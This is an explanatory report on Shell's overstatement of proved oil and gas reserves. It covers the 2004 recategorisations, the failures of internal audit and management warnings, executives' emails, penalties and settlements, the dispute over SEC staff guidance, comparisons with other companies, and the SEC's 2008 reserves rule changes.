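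According to its amended filing, Shell produced 861 million barrels of oil and 3,389 billion cubic feet of gas in 2002. At 5,800 cubic feet to the barrel, the gas equals 584 million barrels of oil equivalent (boe), for a total of 1,445 million boe. Adding back the 14 million boe of Canadian royalty production that Shell had removed gives 1,459 million boe.

Without Kashagan, Shell would have reported a reserves replacement ratio of about 91% instead of 117%, meaning it had not replaced all the oil and gas it produced. Gorgon's 550 million boe would have added about 40 percentage points to the 1997 ratio, if production that year was close to the 1.34 billion boe that the 1998 figures imply.

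Much of the corrected replacement ratio of 121% for 2002 came from acquisitions. Shell bought about 940 million boe of reserves that year, including those it gained by taking over Enterprise Oil, a British producer. Excluding purchases and sales, it replaced only about 66% of its production, through new discoveries, improved recovery and revisions.

### Four announcements in five months

Shell announced its first "recategorisation" on January 9, 2004, moving 3.9 billion barrels of oil equivalent out of the proved class. Shell reported that more than 90% of these barrels were undeveloped. Nigeria and Gorgon accounted for half of the total, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Royal Dutch/Shell reduces its proved oil, gas reserve estimates* (2004).

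On March 18, Shell removed another 250 million boe and postponed its annual report until late May (Dittrick 2004, *Shell cuts reserves again, postpones annual report until May*). On April 19, it removed about 300 million more and put the total reduction at 4.35 billion. The three cuts add up to slightly more than that because part of the January figure did not relate to 2002.

By April, Shell and Ryder Scott had reviewed almost 300 fields, which held about 90% of the company's proved reserves. The errors behind the April cut differed from those found earlier. Most of the cut concerned technical data, and about a third of it came from developed reserves. Shell said it expected to return about 85% of all the removed barrels to proved reserves within ten years.

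The fourth announcement, on May 24, raised the total to 4.47 billion boe. Shell attributed the increase to Canadian royalties that it paid in cash (*Royal Dutch/Shell trims its 2002 reserves again*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2004). The royalties came to 89 million boe, about three-quarters of the difference between the two rounded totals. The revision left Shell with proved reserves of 14.35 billion boe at the end of 2003, enough for 10.2 years of production, and a replacement ratio of 63% for that year.

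A further review in the second half of 2004 led Royal Dutch/Shell to restate another 1,371 million boe. When Shell announced the last of these cuts in February 2005, an analyst at the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie described it as "largely based on technical adjustments", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Royal Dutch/Shell cuts reserves again* (2005).

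## Why did Shell's checks and warnings fail to stop it?

By February 2002, Shell's top executives had been told that 2.3 billion boe of the company's proved reserves might not comply with the SEC's rules. Shell did not tell investors until January 2004. The people who checked the reserves had no power to remove them from the proved total, and the managers who had that power kept hoping that new reserves or better prospects would make removal unnecessary.

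### The reserves auditor

Shell's operating units, the local companies that ran its fields, estimated the reserves and decided which were proved. The SEC found that Shell had not adequately trained the units' staff in the SEC's reporting requirements. In January 2003, Shell's own reserves auditor reported that the units generally did not understand the SEC's rules or Shell's guidelines. Davis Polk, whose findings Royal Dutch/Shell published in summary, partly blamed the guidelines, which it found were badly organized and blurred the difference between the estimates Shell used to plan projects and the proved reserves it had to report.

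Because local units made the estimates, Shell needed a strong central audit. It gave the job to one retired Shell petroleum engineer, who worked part-time and had no staff. From January 1999 that engineer was Anton Barendregt. He briefly visited a few units a year, reaching each one about once every four years, and rated each one "good", "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory". He did not rate any unit "unsatisfactory" until September 2003, although Shell's corrected figures show that 18% to 25% of its reported reserves failed to qualify in every year from 1998 to 2002.

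One reason is that Barendregt tested the reserves against Shell's guidelines as much as against the SEC's rules, so a booking could pass his audit by following a guideline that broke those rules. He also had no authority to make a unit comply with either, and he reported to the managers of the exploration and production division, whose figures he was auditing. He later said that when he pointed out conflicts with the SEC's rules, the units replied that only Shell's guidelines bound them. He thought he should have been more forceful, but said "it would probably have cost me my job in those days".

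Sometimes he argued for keeping doubtful reserves. According to the SEC, he let some stay because he was more optimistic about a project than its local managers were. He also advised managers to submit development plans solely to support a booking, even though they were unlikely ever to carry them out. In October 2000 he supported keeping the reserves booked for Gorgon, the Australian gas field with no customers, despite a local technical opinion that they should be removed. More staff would not have fixed this, because he would still have worked for the people he audited.

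### Why doubtful reserves stayed on the books

Shell's advice to "exert caution" in de-booking reversed the burden of proof in practice. The SEC required reasonable certainty that Gorgon's gas would be recovered. But in September 2002, the group reserves coordinator, who was responsible for the guidelines, concluded that Gorgon should stay booked unless it became "absolutely clear that development will not proceed in a reasonable time frame". Under that standard, a project with an even chance of going ahead could stay booked, even though it would fail the SEC's test.

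By December 2002, staff in the division regarded Gorgon as a "dodgy" booking that did not meet even Shell's own guidelines. Its size made it hard to remove. A later coordinator told Davis Polk that Gorgon had long "stuck out like a sore thumb" but was "too big to swallow". In Brunei, Shell was gradually removing old reserves that did not comply, to avoid "major swings" in the total.

### The warnings from 2000 to 2002

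The January 2000 presentation that criticized Nigeria's production forecasts also put Shell's replacement ratio for 1999 at 37%. The division's managers forcefully rejected that figure, and Shell reported 56%. The corrected ratio was −5%. A month after the presentation, Barendregt wrote that Nigeria could justify its proved reserves only through "significant aspirational upturns" in production. He repeated the concern in his next two annual reports, but the division did not remove any of the reserves.

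In January 2002, after the SEC's staff published their guidance, Barendregt wrote that Shell's practice for booking new fields was "in some cases too lenient". He recommended that Shell book only firm projects that were technically mature and fully economic.

His concern soon reached the Committee of Managing Directors, the group of executives who ran Shell. On February 11, 2002, Walter van de Vijver, who had become head of exploration and production in mid-2001, sent the committee a note on reserves that might not comply with the disclosure rules. About 1 billion boe belonged to projects, such as Gorgon, that might be stopped by environmental, political or commercial obstacles. Another 1.3 billion, in Nigeria, Oman and Abu Dhabi, might still be in the ground when Shell's licenses expired. The total was 12% of the proved reserves Shell had reported for the end of 2001, and about half of the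 overstatement it later admitted for that date. The note did not recommend removing any of these reserves.

Sir Philip Watts, the committee's chairman, had run exploration and production before van de Vijver. He asked for a further presentation. In May, before it took place, he emailed van de Vijver to ask that the review cover every way of achieving a replacement ratio above 100% for 2002, "leaving no stone unturned". Davis Polk pointed out that this target was inconsistent with significant de-booking. If Shell had de-booked the whole 2.3 billion boe in 2002, when it produced about 1.46 billion, that year's ratio would have fallen from the reported 117% to about −40%.

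In his second note, in July 2002, Van de Vijver left out the conflict with the SEC's rules. He did tell the committee that some bookings now looked "somewhat aggressive", and that without those at Gorgon and in onshore Nigeria the ten-year replacement ratio would have been 88% instead of 102%. The minutes record that de-booking was unlikely in the short term, although exposed reserves could not "remain on the books indefinitely". Davis Polk called this a strategy "to play for time".

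Van de Vijver was blunter in other messages that autumn. In September he wrote to his fellow managing directors that the market could be "fooled" only under certain conditions, such as high credibility, and that the division was struggling on all of them. He blamed the weak replacement ratio on "aggressive booking in 1997-2000", when Watts had been in charge. Watts replied in October that he was not contemplating changing what Shell had promised investors. Van de Vijver answered that if he interpreted the disclosure requirements literally, "we would have a real problem". In November he told his staff that they would not have submitted their business plan if they could have been honest about past failures, which he said included "reserves manipulation".

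These messages are strong evidence that both men knew the bookings were in doubt, but weaker evidence that either saw this as a question of honesty with investors. Davis Polk concluded that the executives treated it mainly as a business problem, and van de Vijver had a business reason to complain. His predecessor's early bookings made his own targets harder to meet, because he could not count the same barrels again when the projects went ahead.

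### Setting doubtful reserves against hoped-for ones

In September 2002, Shell began a catalogue of proved reserves that it might have to remove. By July 2003 the catalogue listed about 1 billion boe of "exposures" and 1.6 billion of "threats". The division told the managing directors that 1,040 million boe, or 5% of reserves, was potentially at risk, but again recommended no action. It argued that Shell could offset any loss by counting gas that it had so far left out of its reserves.

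This was "fuel and flare" gas, which an operator burns on site to run equipment or to get rid of the gas. The division believed that Shell had about 1 billion boe of it. Adding that to the reported total would almost exactly offset the 1,040 million boe at risk. Shell had earlier hoped to offset Gorgon similarly, with new reserves at Sunrise.

The argument would have been poor even if the estimate had been right. It did not cover the 1.6 billion boe of threats. Rule 4-10 also applied to each quantity Shell reported as proved, so finding another billion barrels would not have made a billion already reported qualify. Investors would presumably also have wanted to know that Shell was replacing gas it had hoped to sell with gas it was going to burn.

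The estimate was too high. On October 20, 2003, staff told van de Vijver that fuel and flare gas would provide only about 300 million boe, for reasons they did not yet understand. Based on the July figures, this increased the shortfall from 40 million boe to 740 million.

The group audit committee, made up of outside directors, met the next day. It had asked for a briefing on proved reserves, and its papers included a note dated August 26. The note listed possible conflicts with the SEC's rules but advised that fuel and flare gas offset "much, if not all" of the exposure. The SEC accepted that the division may have believed this in August. But at the meeting, the division's representatives did not mention the lower estimate. They also did not tell the directors that Barendregt had just rated Nigeria "unsatisfactory", or that the internal review there had found about 750 million boe without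 supporting projects.

Van de Vijver later blamed an "unspoken rule" against going directly to board members or the audit committee. He said he had relied on the chairman and the chief financial officer to inform them.

### The last two months

On November 9, 2003, after a performance review he considered unfair, van de Vijver emailed Watts that he was "becoming sick and tired about lying" about Shell's reserves. Watts told nobody about the email until late December or early January.

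On December 2, staff gave van de Vijver a memorandum that put the non-compliant reserves at about 2.3 billion boe. It included legal advice that once management accepted that the 2002 figures were materially wrong, Shell had to tell all investors without delay and could not wait for its next annual report in April. Van de Vijver replied that the document was "absolute dynamite" and "needs to be destroyed". Its author consulted Shell's lawyers, who made sure that copies survived. Shell announced the first cut five weeks later.

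The estimate in the memorandum was almost the same as the one in van de Vijver's note of February 2002. The legal advice and the bad audits in Nigeria and Oman were new. Davis Polk found that the managing directors had been discussing possible disclosure problems without a lawyer present who knew securities law. Such a lawyer would plausibly have made them address those problems much sooner.

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) fined Shell £17 million in August 2004 after concluding that it had published false or misleading reserves figures despite warnings from 2000 to 2003, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Fines Shell £17,000,000 For Market Abuse* (2004). Watts disputed this. His lawyers replied in Mondaq's *Letter from Sir Philiip Watts to the FSA* (2004) that none of the warnings had called the reserves false or told Shell to de-book them. They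 added that he had asked for follow-up each time and had ordered a thorough review after learning of the two bad audits on November 18, 2003.

The lawyers were right that the notes to the managing directors did not recommend de-booking. But the February 2002 note said that Shell's guidelines were "no longer fully aligned with the SEC rules", and an executive who read that had good reason to ask which reserves would fail to meet those rules. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Closes Enquiries Into Shell Individuals* (2005) reports that the FSA ended its enquiries into individuals without taking action.

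### Bonuses tied to reserves

Shell's managers had "scorecards" that affected their bonuses and included additions to proved reserves. In a speech to the Society of Petroleum Engineers in Norway in September 2002, Barendregt warned against any use of reserves in judging the performance of staff or managers, according to Neftegaz.RU's *Shell Had Warning*. Shell kept linking bonuses to reserves until 2004.

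Shareholders who sued Shell in the United States put more emphasis on pay. *In Re Royal Dutch/Shell Transport Securities Litigation* (Bissell, 2005), a judge's ruling on whether the case could proceed, sets out their allegations. They alleged that Barendregt had written in January 2003 that senior managers in the division had refused to give up reserves-related bonuses, and that he considered the targets a potential threat to the integrity of the estimates. They also alleged that Watts's salary more than doubled between 1999 and 2002 and that van de Vijver's tripled between 2001 and 2002, in both cases largely because of reserves. However, both men were promoted in 2001, which would explain at least some of the increase.

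The FSA also criticized Shell's incentives. Davis Polk's published summary did not state how much money was at stake. Davis Polk considered the amount irrelevant because people at Shell had come to believe that the scorecards influenced behavior. That is a good reason to remove the incentive, but it does not show that bonuses caused the overbooking. The evidence that managers worried about the share price is more direct. The day before his "lying" email, van de Vijver told a colleague that the replacement ratio influenced the share price more than anything else.

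### What the external auditors did

KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) jointly audited Shell's accounts, but the reserves were in the unaudited supplementary information. Auditors had only limited duties for that information, according to an SEC letter to a congressman, described in Akin Gump's *Recent Developments Underscore the Need to Proactively Review and Improve Internal Controls* (2004). The auditing standard required them to ask managers how they had prepared the figures and to compare the reserves with recent production and with the accounts. If they still had substantial doubts after further questions, they were supposed to disclose those doubts in their audit opinion. Both firms gave Shell clean opinions for every year from 1998 to 2002.

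The shareholders alleged that the audit firms had doubts. According to Bissell, the shareholders cited the January 2000 presentation, which described Gorgon as a point of contention with the external auditors for the previous two years. They also alleged that both firms had received Barendregt's critical memoranda of January 2002 and January 2003. The firms answered that they had been asking questions, as auditors should, and that the memoranda concerned only a small part of the reserves. Bissell allowed the claims against KPMG's Dutch firm and PwC's British firm to go ahead, but he did not find that the shareholders were right, because at that stage he had to draw every inference in their favor.

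The firms' answer has some support. The Independent reported that Barendregt had judged only about 1% of Shell's 2002 reserves to be at risk of overstatement. That is roughly 190 million boe, while the managing directors had seen an estimate of 2.3 billion. An auditor who read only Barendregt's memoranda could have known that the system was weak without knowing how large the error was.

The auditors nevertheless reassured Shell's executives. Watts's lawyers noted that KPMG had vouched for Barendregt's competence and independence in a three-page opinion in December 2002. In a passage the lawyers quote, the FSA replied in effect that KPMG's review "did not constitute an audit of Shell's proved reserves". Judith Boynton, the chief financial officer, told Davis Polk that she had relied on the external auditors and on Shell's internal sign-offs. She was therefore relying on KPMG, which had vouched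 for Barendregt even though he worked for the managers who booked the reserves.

Boynton was also poorly placed to investigate. The finance heads of Shell's businesses did not report to her until Shell changed the reporting lines in response to the investigation. Davis Polk found that she did almost nothing to look into the bookings independently before late 2003, but acknowledged that her responsibility may have exceeded her authority.

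### Shell's reforms

Shell changed most of these arrangements in 2003 and 2004:

| Control | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves auditor | One part-time engineer reporting to exploration and production | More staff and outside experts, reporting to internal audit, with direct access to the audit committee |
| Audit visits | About once every four years | Every year for major units |
| Guidelines | No customer or commitment required for new regions | Sales agreement for gas, and a final investment decision for significant projects |
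| Reserves coordinator | Reported to planners | Reported to the head of technology |
| Approval | Units' figures, with little challenge from above | Regional peer review, then approval by the managing directors and review by the audit committee |
| Bonuses | Reserves counted on scorecards | Reserves removed, at least for the time being |
| Business finance heads | Did not report to the group's finance chief | Reported to the finance chief |

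Davis Polk also wanted the committee that approved bookings to include a securities lawyer and to reexamine old reserves as well as new ones. It recommended that Shell move people between jobs less often, because several of the failures came from short tenures in key posts. Local chief reservoir engineers would have to document each booking, which nobody had done for Gorgon. Shell promised the SEC that it would spend an extra $5 million on a compliance program under its legal director.

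The new controls soon exposed more errors. In April 2004, Malcolm Brinded, the new head of exploration and production, said he was confident that the reserves now met the SEC's requirements. Shell later had to remove about 1.4 billion boe more. Its management attributed the cut to the rigor of the new reviews, which had "produced results that we did not anticipate", according to the transcript in StatementDog's *殼牌 (SHEL) 2004 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

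## Who was held responsible, and was the rule itself to blame?

Shell paid about $750 million in penalties and settlements over its reserves, and three of its executives lost their posts, but neither the SEC nor the FSA took action against any individual. Watts's lawyers blamed the SEC, arguing that its staff had tightened an unclear rule without authority and that other oil companies had booked reserves much as Shell had. They had good evidence about some kinds of booking but little that would excuse the largest bookings.

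### What Shell paid

Shell Transport's shares fell 7.5% on January 9, 2004, from 401p to 371p, cutting its market value by about £2.9 billion. The FSA gave these figures in its August 2004 statement announcing a £17 million fine against Shell, which Mondo Visione carried. The FSA's previous highest fine was £4 million, against the bank Credit Suisse First Boston, according to The Independent's *Regulators to pursue former Shell chiefs over market abuse*. The SEC's $120 million penalty was larger, but still little more than 1% of Shell's 2002 profit.

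The FSA passed its fines back to the industry it regulated, so the £17 million did not go to shareholders who had lost money. In the United States, the SEC could return only "disgorgement", the gains a wrongdoer gives up, until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let it return penalties as well. Shell's disgorgement was $1, according to the SEC's *Royal Dutch Petroleum Company and the "Shell" Transport and Trading Company, P.L.C* (2004). The SEC (2010) announced that it would distribute about $113.5 million to more than 84,000 investors in the United States and 56 other countries, an average of roughly $1,350 each.

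Shell paid more to settle private lawsuits. It agreed to pay $352.6 million to people who had bought its shares outside the United States between April 8, 1999, and March 18, 2004, "without admitting any wrongdoing", as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Shell Settlement and the Dutch Act on Collective Settlement* quotes the agreement. It then added $28.4 million to match the terms it had given American investors. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal made the agreement binding on all these buyers unless they opted out. No Dutch court had done this before for such a large international settlement, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeals Declares Shell Settlement Binding*, by the Shell Reserves Compensation Foundation and Royal Dutch Shell.

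In September 2008, a judge approved the American settlement, which had a minimum cash value of $122.5 million. Bernstein Liebhard (2008), the investors' law firm, reported that this included $33 million for lawyers' fees and expenses. Shell also agreed to pay $90 million to members of its US retirement plans, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Shell Agrees to $90M Pension Suit Settlement*. The magazine CFO reported that four suits against Shell's directors were settled for a further $9.2 million and changes to the company's governance.

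These sums add up to about $750 million, before interest and administrative costs. The company paid, so its shareholders at the time bore the cost. An investor who had bought shares in 1995 and kept them was not covered by either class settlement but, as an owner, helped pay for both.

### What happened to the executives

On March 3, 2004, Watts and van de Vijver resigned at the request of the boards of Shell's two parent companies. Boynton stepped aside as chief financial officer on April 19. According to Energy News Bulletin's *Watts pockets $2.6m from Shell*, Watts received a pension of £584,070 a year and a lump sum of £1,057,971 based on what he could have expected to earn by his normal retirement date in June 2005.

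When the SEC settled with Shell, Harold Degenhardt, head of the SEC's Fort Worth office, said the agency's continuing investigation would focus on, among other things, "the people responsible for Shell's failures". The FSA closed its inquiries into individuals in November 2005. *US Regulator Clears ex-Shell Boss* (Oil Change International, 2006) reported that the SEC decided at the end of August 2006 to take no action against Watts, and also ended its inquiries into Boynton and van de Vijver. *SEC clears Watts over Shell reserves scandal* (Harrison, 2006) reported that the US Justice Department was also understood to have decided not to proceed. Watts told reporters he had "acted in good faith throughout". *Shell execs won't face charges* (Beard, 2006) observed that the company was fined heavily but "no individual takes the heat".

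"Clears" is too strong a word for these decisions. The FSA's two-sentence statement gave no reasons, and a regulator may drop a case because it doubts it can win. The SEC's position was also odd, because its order found that Shell knew its reserves did not qualify or was reckless in not knowing. The order explains that the law treats the officers' state of mind as the company's, so the finding implies that at least one officer knew or was reckless.

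But Shell had consented to that finding without admitting it, and the order did not bind anyone else. To win against Watts, the SEC would have had to prove intent or severe recklessness. Watts could have answered that Shell's experts and auditors had approved the figures, and that the rule did not require what the SEC's staff said it required.

### The dispute over staff guidance

Watts's lawyers made the argument about the rule in a letter to the SEC on August 1, 2006, four weeks before the agency dropped the case. Goldstein (2008) resubmitted the letter when the SEC was considering changes to the rule. The letter is advocacy, and Goldstein chose which passages to quote. But many of them come from correspondence between the SEC and oil companies that Watts had obtained by subpoena, and this correspondence is better evidence than the conclusions Goldstein drew from it.

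Goldstein objected to the staff guidance of 2000 and 2001 on markets, project commitment and license renewals. He attributed it to the Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews companies' filings, and complained that two petroleum engineers there, Ronald Winfrey and James Murphy, were dictating terms to a whole industry. In July 2000, Murphy emailed Ron Harrell of Ryder Scott to say that the guidance was online and that the staff were not formally asking for public comments, since it was "not really a change in the rulemaking". US agencies normally have to invite comments before they change a rule. Goldstein argued that the guidance did change Rule 4-10 and was therefore unenforceable.

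The SEC's lawyers accepted part of this. They wrote that Rule 4-10 and Statement 69 "say what they say" and that staff opinions "do not change their terms". The guidance was therefore not binding, but it may still have correctly described what "reasonable certainty" already meant. If it did, a company could break the rule by doing what the guidance warned against.

The staff sometimes demanded more than their published guidance required. The guidance listed a signed sales contract as one of several possible signs of commitment. But in a presentation to the Society of Petroleum Engineers in 2000, the staff said that gas without a pipeline was not proved until "an approved sales contract exists" and the pipeline and facilities had been built. In 2003 they told Total, the French oil company, that they would object to any proved reserves at Kashagan until Kazakhstan's government had formally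 approved the development plan.

BP told the SEC staff in 2002 that it had booked proved reserves in 17 of its 23 deepwater developments in the Gulf of Mexico without first testing whether the wells would flow. In April 2004 the staff changed their position and relaxed the flow-test requirement for the Gulf, but not for the rest of the world.

ExxonMobil complained in a letter to the SEC that staff guidance could be seen as "effectively amending" the rule without formal rulemaking. Goldstein dates the letter to July 2003 in one place and May 2004 in another. The later date fits the rest of the correspondence better and would put the letter four months after Shell's first announcement. The letter shows that another large company shared the objection, but not what Shell believed when it booked its reserves.

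The consulting firm Cambridge Energy Research Associates (CERA) made a broader complaint in its 2005 study, *In Search of Reasonable Certainty*. In a passage Goldstein quotes, it wrote that the SEC appeared to have moved from reasonable certainty toward "absolute certainty". It also thought companies and the SEC had begun to treat the results of private discussions as rules.

*The search for reasonable certainty in reserves disclosures*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that CERA consulted widely, including with some 50 investor representatives. But many of the 32 organizations that supported the study, by CERA's (2008) count, had an interest in its outcome. They included BP and ExxonMobil, whose bookings the SEC's staff were questioning, and KPMG and PwC, which had audited Shell. The study addressed no specific company, as Dittrick (2005) reported in *CERA*, so it was not a defense of Shell.

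Goldstein also cited an SEC commissioner, Atkins (2005), who said in *Remarks before the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants* that "enforcement actions should not be built around staff pronouncements" and that any approach the SEC wanted everyone to follow should go through public comment. Atkins was giving his personal views on accounting and did not mention Shell or oil reserves. He also said he did not object to staff explaining or applying an existing rule, and Murphy had described the reserves guidance in those terms.

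The securities lawyer Stan Keller had already defended staff interpretation after Atkins gave similar speeches that spring, writing that the system "has worked well for many years". *The Role of the SEC Staff's Informal Guidance* (2005), which quotes Keller, adds that Atkins had been particularly concerned with parts of the SEC other than the Division of Corporation Finance.

### What other companies had booked

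Goldstein's evidence helps Shell most on licenses. In April 2001, Chevron told the SEC that it had booked Nigerian oil that it would not produce before two leases expired in 2008. Chevron expected to renew them because it had renewed seven others in 1999 and because Nigerian law entitled companies to renewal if they met their obligations. The SEC staff did not challenge this. Total had booked about 200 million boe in Nigeria on similar grounds. Treating Shell differently would have been hard to justify if licenses had been its only problem in Nigeria, but much of the oil it had booked there had no project to produce it.

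The partners in the Kashagan field disagreed about when to book proved reserves. Shell and Total booked them at the end of 2002, and ExxonMobil did so at the end of 2003. ConocoPhillips had booked nothing by April 2004. Total's own consultant, Ryder Scott, had advised that no reserves could count as proved until the government approved the plan. ExxonMobil's president, Rex Tillerson, told analysts that his company had booked the field because approval was "imminent".

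After the approval came, SEC staff told ExxonMobil that it had booked the reserves too early but could keep them in its 2003 report, and they made a similar concession to Total. Yet the SEC listed Shell's Kashagan booking among the failures in its fraud case. Goldstein called this inconsistent, and he was right about that booking considered on its own.

Other companies had also ignored year-end prices. ExxonMobil used its planning prices and calculated that year-end prices would have changed its proved reserves by between −5.5% (in 1998) and +1.9% (in 2002). Chevron used a mixture of actual and planning prices. In 2004 both companies insisted that their methods complied with the rule. But Rule 4-10 referred to prices "as of the date the estimate is made", which is hard to read as a company's forecast. The common use of planning prices therefore suggests lax enforcement more than an unclear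 rule.

The same letters are evidence against Shell on project commitment, because Gorgon would have failed the tests that four other companies described. ConocoPhillips told the SEC that for significant projects it required approval from its management, its partners and the government before booking reserves. Eni, the Italian oil company, waited for formal project approval and substantial spending. ExxonMobil wrote that "we do not book reserves unless we have committed to invest in their development". BP argued that the rule did not require gas contracts, but said that it waited for a contract anyway where there was no established gas market.

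Goldstein's nearest parallel to Gorgon is an Indonesian gas field that the Spanish company Repsol had booked as reserves in 1999. In June 2004 the SEC's staff told Repsol to remove it because the gas had no market and the field had no approved development plan. Repsol replied that it had just signed a preliminary sales agreement and expected approval within months. This shows that Shell was not the only company to book gas too early, but it doesn't show that the rule allowed the practice.

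### How the partners booked Ormen Lange

Ormen Lange is a better example of an unclear rule. The partners in this Norwegian gas field had all agreed on a development plan and on how much gas they expected to recover, but they reported very different proved reserves.

Norsk Hydro reported that its final booking was 49% of its share of the expected recovery, which implies about 2.6 billion boe for the whole field. Shell owned 17.04% of the field, according to a notice from BP. BP had a 10% stake and booked 80% of its share, as The Independent's *BP torments Shell with oil reserves revision* reported. Shell had planned to book 256 million boe at the end of 2003 but cut this to 90 million in March 2004, according to Dittrick. The bookings can be compared by working out what each implies for the whole field:

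| Partner | Proved reserves, million boe | Share of partner's expected recovery | Implied proved reserves for the whole field, billion boe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | about 210 | 80% | 2.1 |
| Norsk Hydro, before talks with the SEC | 336 | 70% | 1.9 |
| Norsk Hydro, after the talks | 234 | 49% | 1.3 |
| Shell, original plan | 256 | 57% | 1.5 |
| Shell, after its review | 90 | 20% | 0.5 |

BP's final figure implies four times as much proved gas at Ormen Lange as Shell's. The companies disagreed about how far from a well they could count gas as proved. The usual limit of one drilling unit beyond a productive one works on land in the United States and Canada, where regulators set the spacing of wells. Ormen Lange covers 350 square kilometers of the Norwegian Sea and had four exploration and appraisal wells, with no official drilling units around them.

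Hydro told the SEC that its well data and seismic surveys agreed closely enough to demonstrate the "certainty" the rule required beyond that limit. Shell had also relied on seismic surveys between the wells, but decided it lacked the supporting evidence the SEC's guidance required. Neither company changed its forecast of what the field would produce. Hydro's chief executive, Eivind Reiten, called the cut "simply a question of the methodology", according to The Irish Times' *Norsk Hydro cuts reserves estimates*.

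Disputes of this kind explain little of Shell's correction, because reserves too far from a well made up only about 4% of it.

### Restatements by other companies

If the rule had been too unclear to follow, other companies should have had to make large corrections too, and some did. Bala Dharan told the House Financial Services Committee in July 2004 that El Paso, an American gas company, had cut its proved gas reserves by 41%. He also listed smaller restatements by Forest Oil, Vintage Petroleum, Nexen, Husky Energy and Western Gas Resources. But Dharan did not think the definitions were at fault. He argued they were so strict that large downward revisions for technical reasons should be hard to imagine when prices were rising and recovery methods were improving.

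Shell cut its reserves by 23%, while corrections at two of its European competitors were much smaller. Norsk Hydro's reserves fell by 6.6%, or 161 million boe, mostly because of Ormen Lange. An Angolan field that still needed formal government approval accounted for 26 million boe of the fall. BP raised its reserves by 23 million barrels, or about 0.1%, partly because it had changed how it interpreted the SEC's rules on fuel gas and technology.

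The comparison probably makes the other companies look better than they were. Shell reviewed most of its reserves with outside help. The SEC's staff insisted that Shell restate earlier years, but let ExxonMobil and Total keep their Kashagan bookings. A review as thorough as Shell's might have found more errors at the other companies, though it would have had to find a great many to match Shell's 23%.

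### How much was open to argument?

Shell's 4.47 billion boe can be roughly divided by how well Watts's argument fits each part:

| Part of the overstatement | Million boe | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other large companies had made similar bookings: planning prices (310), gas or oil too far from a well (180), Kashagan (380) | 870 | 19% |
| No customer or no supporting project: Gorgon (550), part of Nigeria (750), part of Oman (249) | 1,550 | 35% |
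| Everything else, mostly projects at an early stage | 2,050 | 46% |

For the 870 million boe, Watts's lawyers could fairly ask why the SEC had accused only Shell of fraud.

The case against booking the 1,550 million boe does not depend on the SEC staff's guidance. Shell booked Gorgon three years before the guidance existed, under a rule that already required reasonable certainty, and Shell's own staff later judged that the booking failed even the company's guidelines. Oil is also far from reasonably certain to be recovered if no project in the company's business plan will produce it. Goldstein replied that Shell had regarded its Nigerian production forecasts as achievable and had met them until at least mid-2004. The SEC had found the opposite, and because Shell settled, no court had to decide who was right.

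For the remaining 2 billion boe, much depends on how firmly a company must commit to a project before recovery is reasonably certain, and honest engineers could disagree about that. But Shell's managers already believed its approach was flawed, which counts against the company. The SEC found that by the end of 2001 Shell realized its guidelines fell short on markets and commitment, but it did not correct them until September 2003. On February 25, 2002, van de Vijver told his fellow managing directors that the SEC's clarifications had shown Shell's approach to be "too aggressive" in many cases. He warned that this might affect about 1 billion boe already on the books, including Gorgon and Ormen Lange.

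Watts's lawyers could answer that these managers had noticed a conflict with the staff's opinions, not with the rule. Shell did argue the point with the SEC, writing in April 2003 that demanding very tangible evidence of commitment would go "substantially beyond the intent" of the definitions. A company is entitled to say that to a regulator, but Shell did not tell its investors about the dispute or how many barrels depended on it. When Chevron gave way over year-end prices in 2004, it promised to describe the method in its annual report and to explain the effect on its reserves if prices were volatile. Shell could have made a similar disclosure in 2002 without conceding that the staff were right.

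Shell later accepted the stricter standard. Its new internal rules of June 2005 described reasonable certainty as a "rationally high standard" that matched the meaning of "proved", according to Ryder Scott's *Reservoir Solutions* (2005).

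## What did the SEC change in 2008?

The SEC rewrote its reserves rules in 2008, thirty years after it first adopted them. It accepted new kinds of geological evidence, replaced the year-end price with an annual average, and lifted the ban on reporting probable and possible reserves. It kept reasonable certainty as the standard for proved reserves and wrote into the rule several of the commercial tests that Watts's lawyers had dismissed as staff opinion.

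### From questions to a rule

The SEC began on December 12, 2007, with a concept release, which asks for views before the agency proposes a rule. The release contained 15 questions, and the SEC received 80 letters in response from oil companies, accountants, engineers, rating agencies, campaigners and others. Almost everyone wanted some change, according to the SEC's July 2008 proposal, but they disagreed about what kind. The mining and oil company BHP Billiton and the law firm White & Case preferred broad principles that could adapt as technology improved. The American producer Apache, the rating agency Moody's and the campaign group Oil Change International worried that principles would leave too much to judgment and make companies harder to compare.

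The July proposal drew another 65 letters. The SEC adopted the final rule at the end of December and explained its choices in *Modernization of Oil and Gas Reporting* (2009). Companies first had to follow the rule in annual reports for fiscal years ending on or after December 31, 2009. The SEC did not let them switch early, because investors would then have had to compare figures prepared under two sets of rules.

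| Subject | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable certainty | No definition | A "high degree of confidence", or at least a 90% probability in a probabilistic estimate |
| Geological evidence | Production or a conclusive flow test; nothing below the lowest oil or gas found in a well | Any "reliable technology" |
| Land beyond the units next to a productive well | "Certainty" | Reasonable certainty |
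| Price | Last day of the fiscal year | Average of 12 first-of-month prices |
| Undrilled locations | No fixed time limit | A plan to drill within five years, unless specific circumstances justify longer |
| Markets, permits, financing and license renewals | Mostly staff guidance | Part of the rule |
| Probable and possible reserves | Banned from filings | Optional |
| Oil sands, shale and coal | Excluded | Included, but coal and oil shale only if they will become oil or gas |

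### A high degree of confidence

The SEC first proposed to define reasonable certainty as "much more likely to be achieved than not", which echoed its staff's wording from 2000. Apache, the EIA, the Society of Petroleum Engineers and others preferred "high degree of confidence", the phrase in the Petroleum Resources Management System, because they thought a second phrase for the same idea would cause confusion. Evolution Petroleum, a small producer, asked for legal protection until a court had interpreted the new words.

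The SEC replied that the two phrases meant the same thing, and used both. It added that as data accumulate, the estimate of what a field will ultimately produce should be "much more likely to increase or remain constant than to decrease". It also adopted the 90% level for probabilistic estimates, a step its staff had considered premature eight years earlier.

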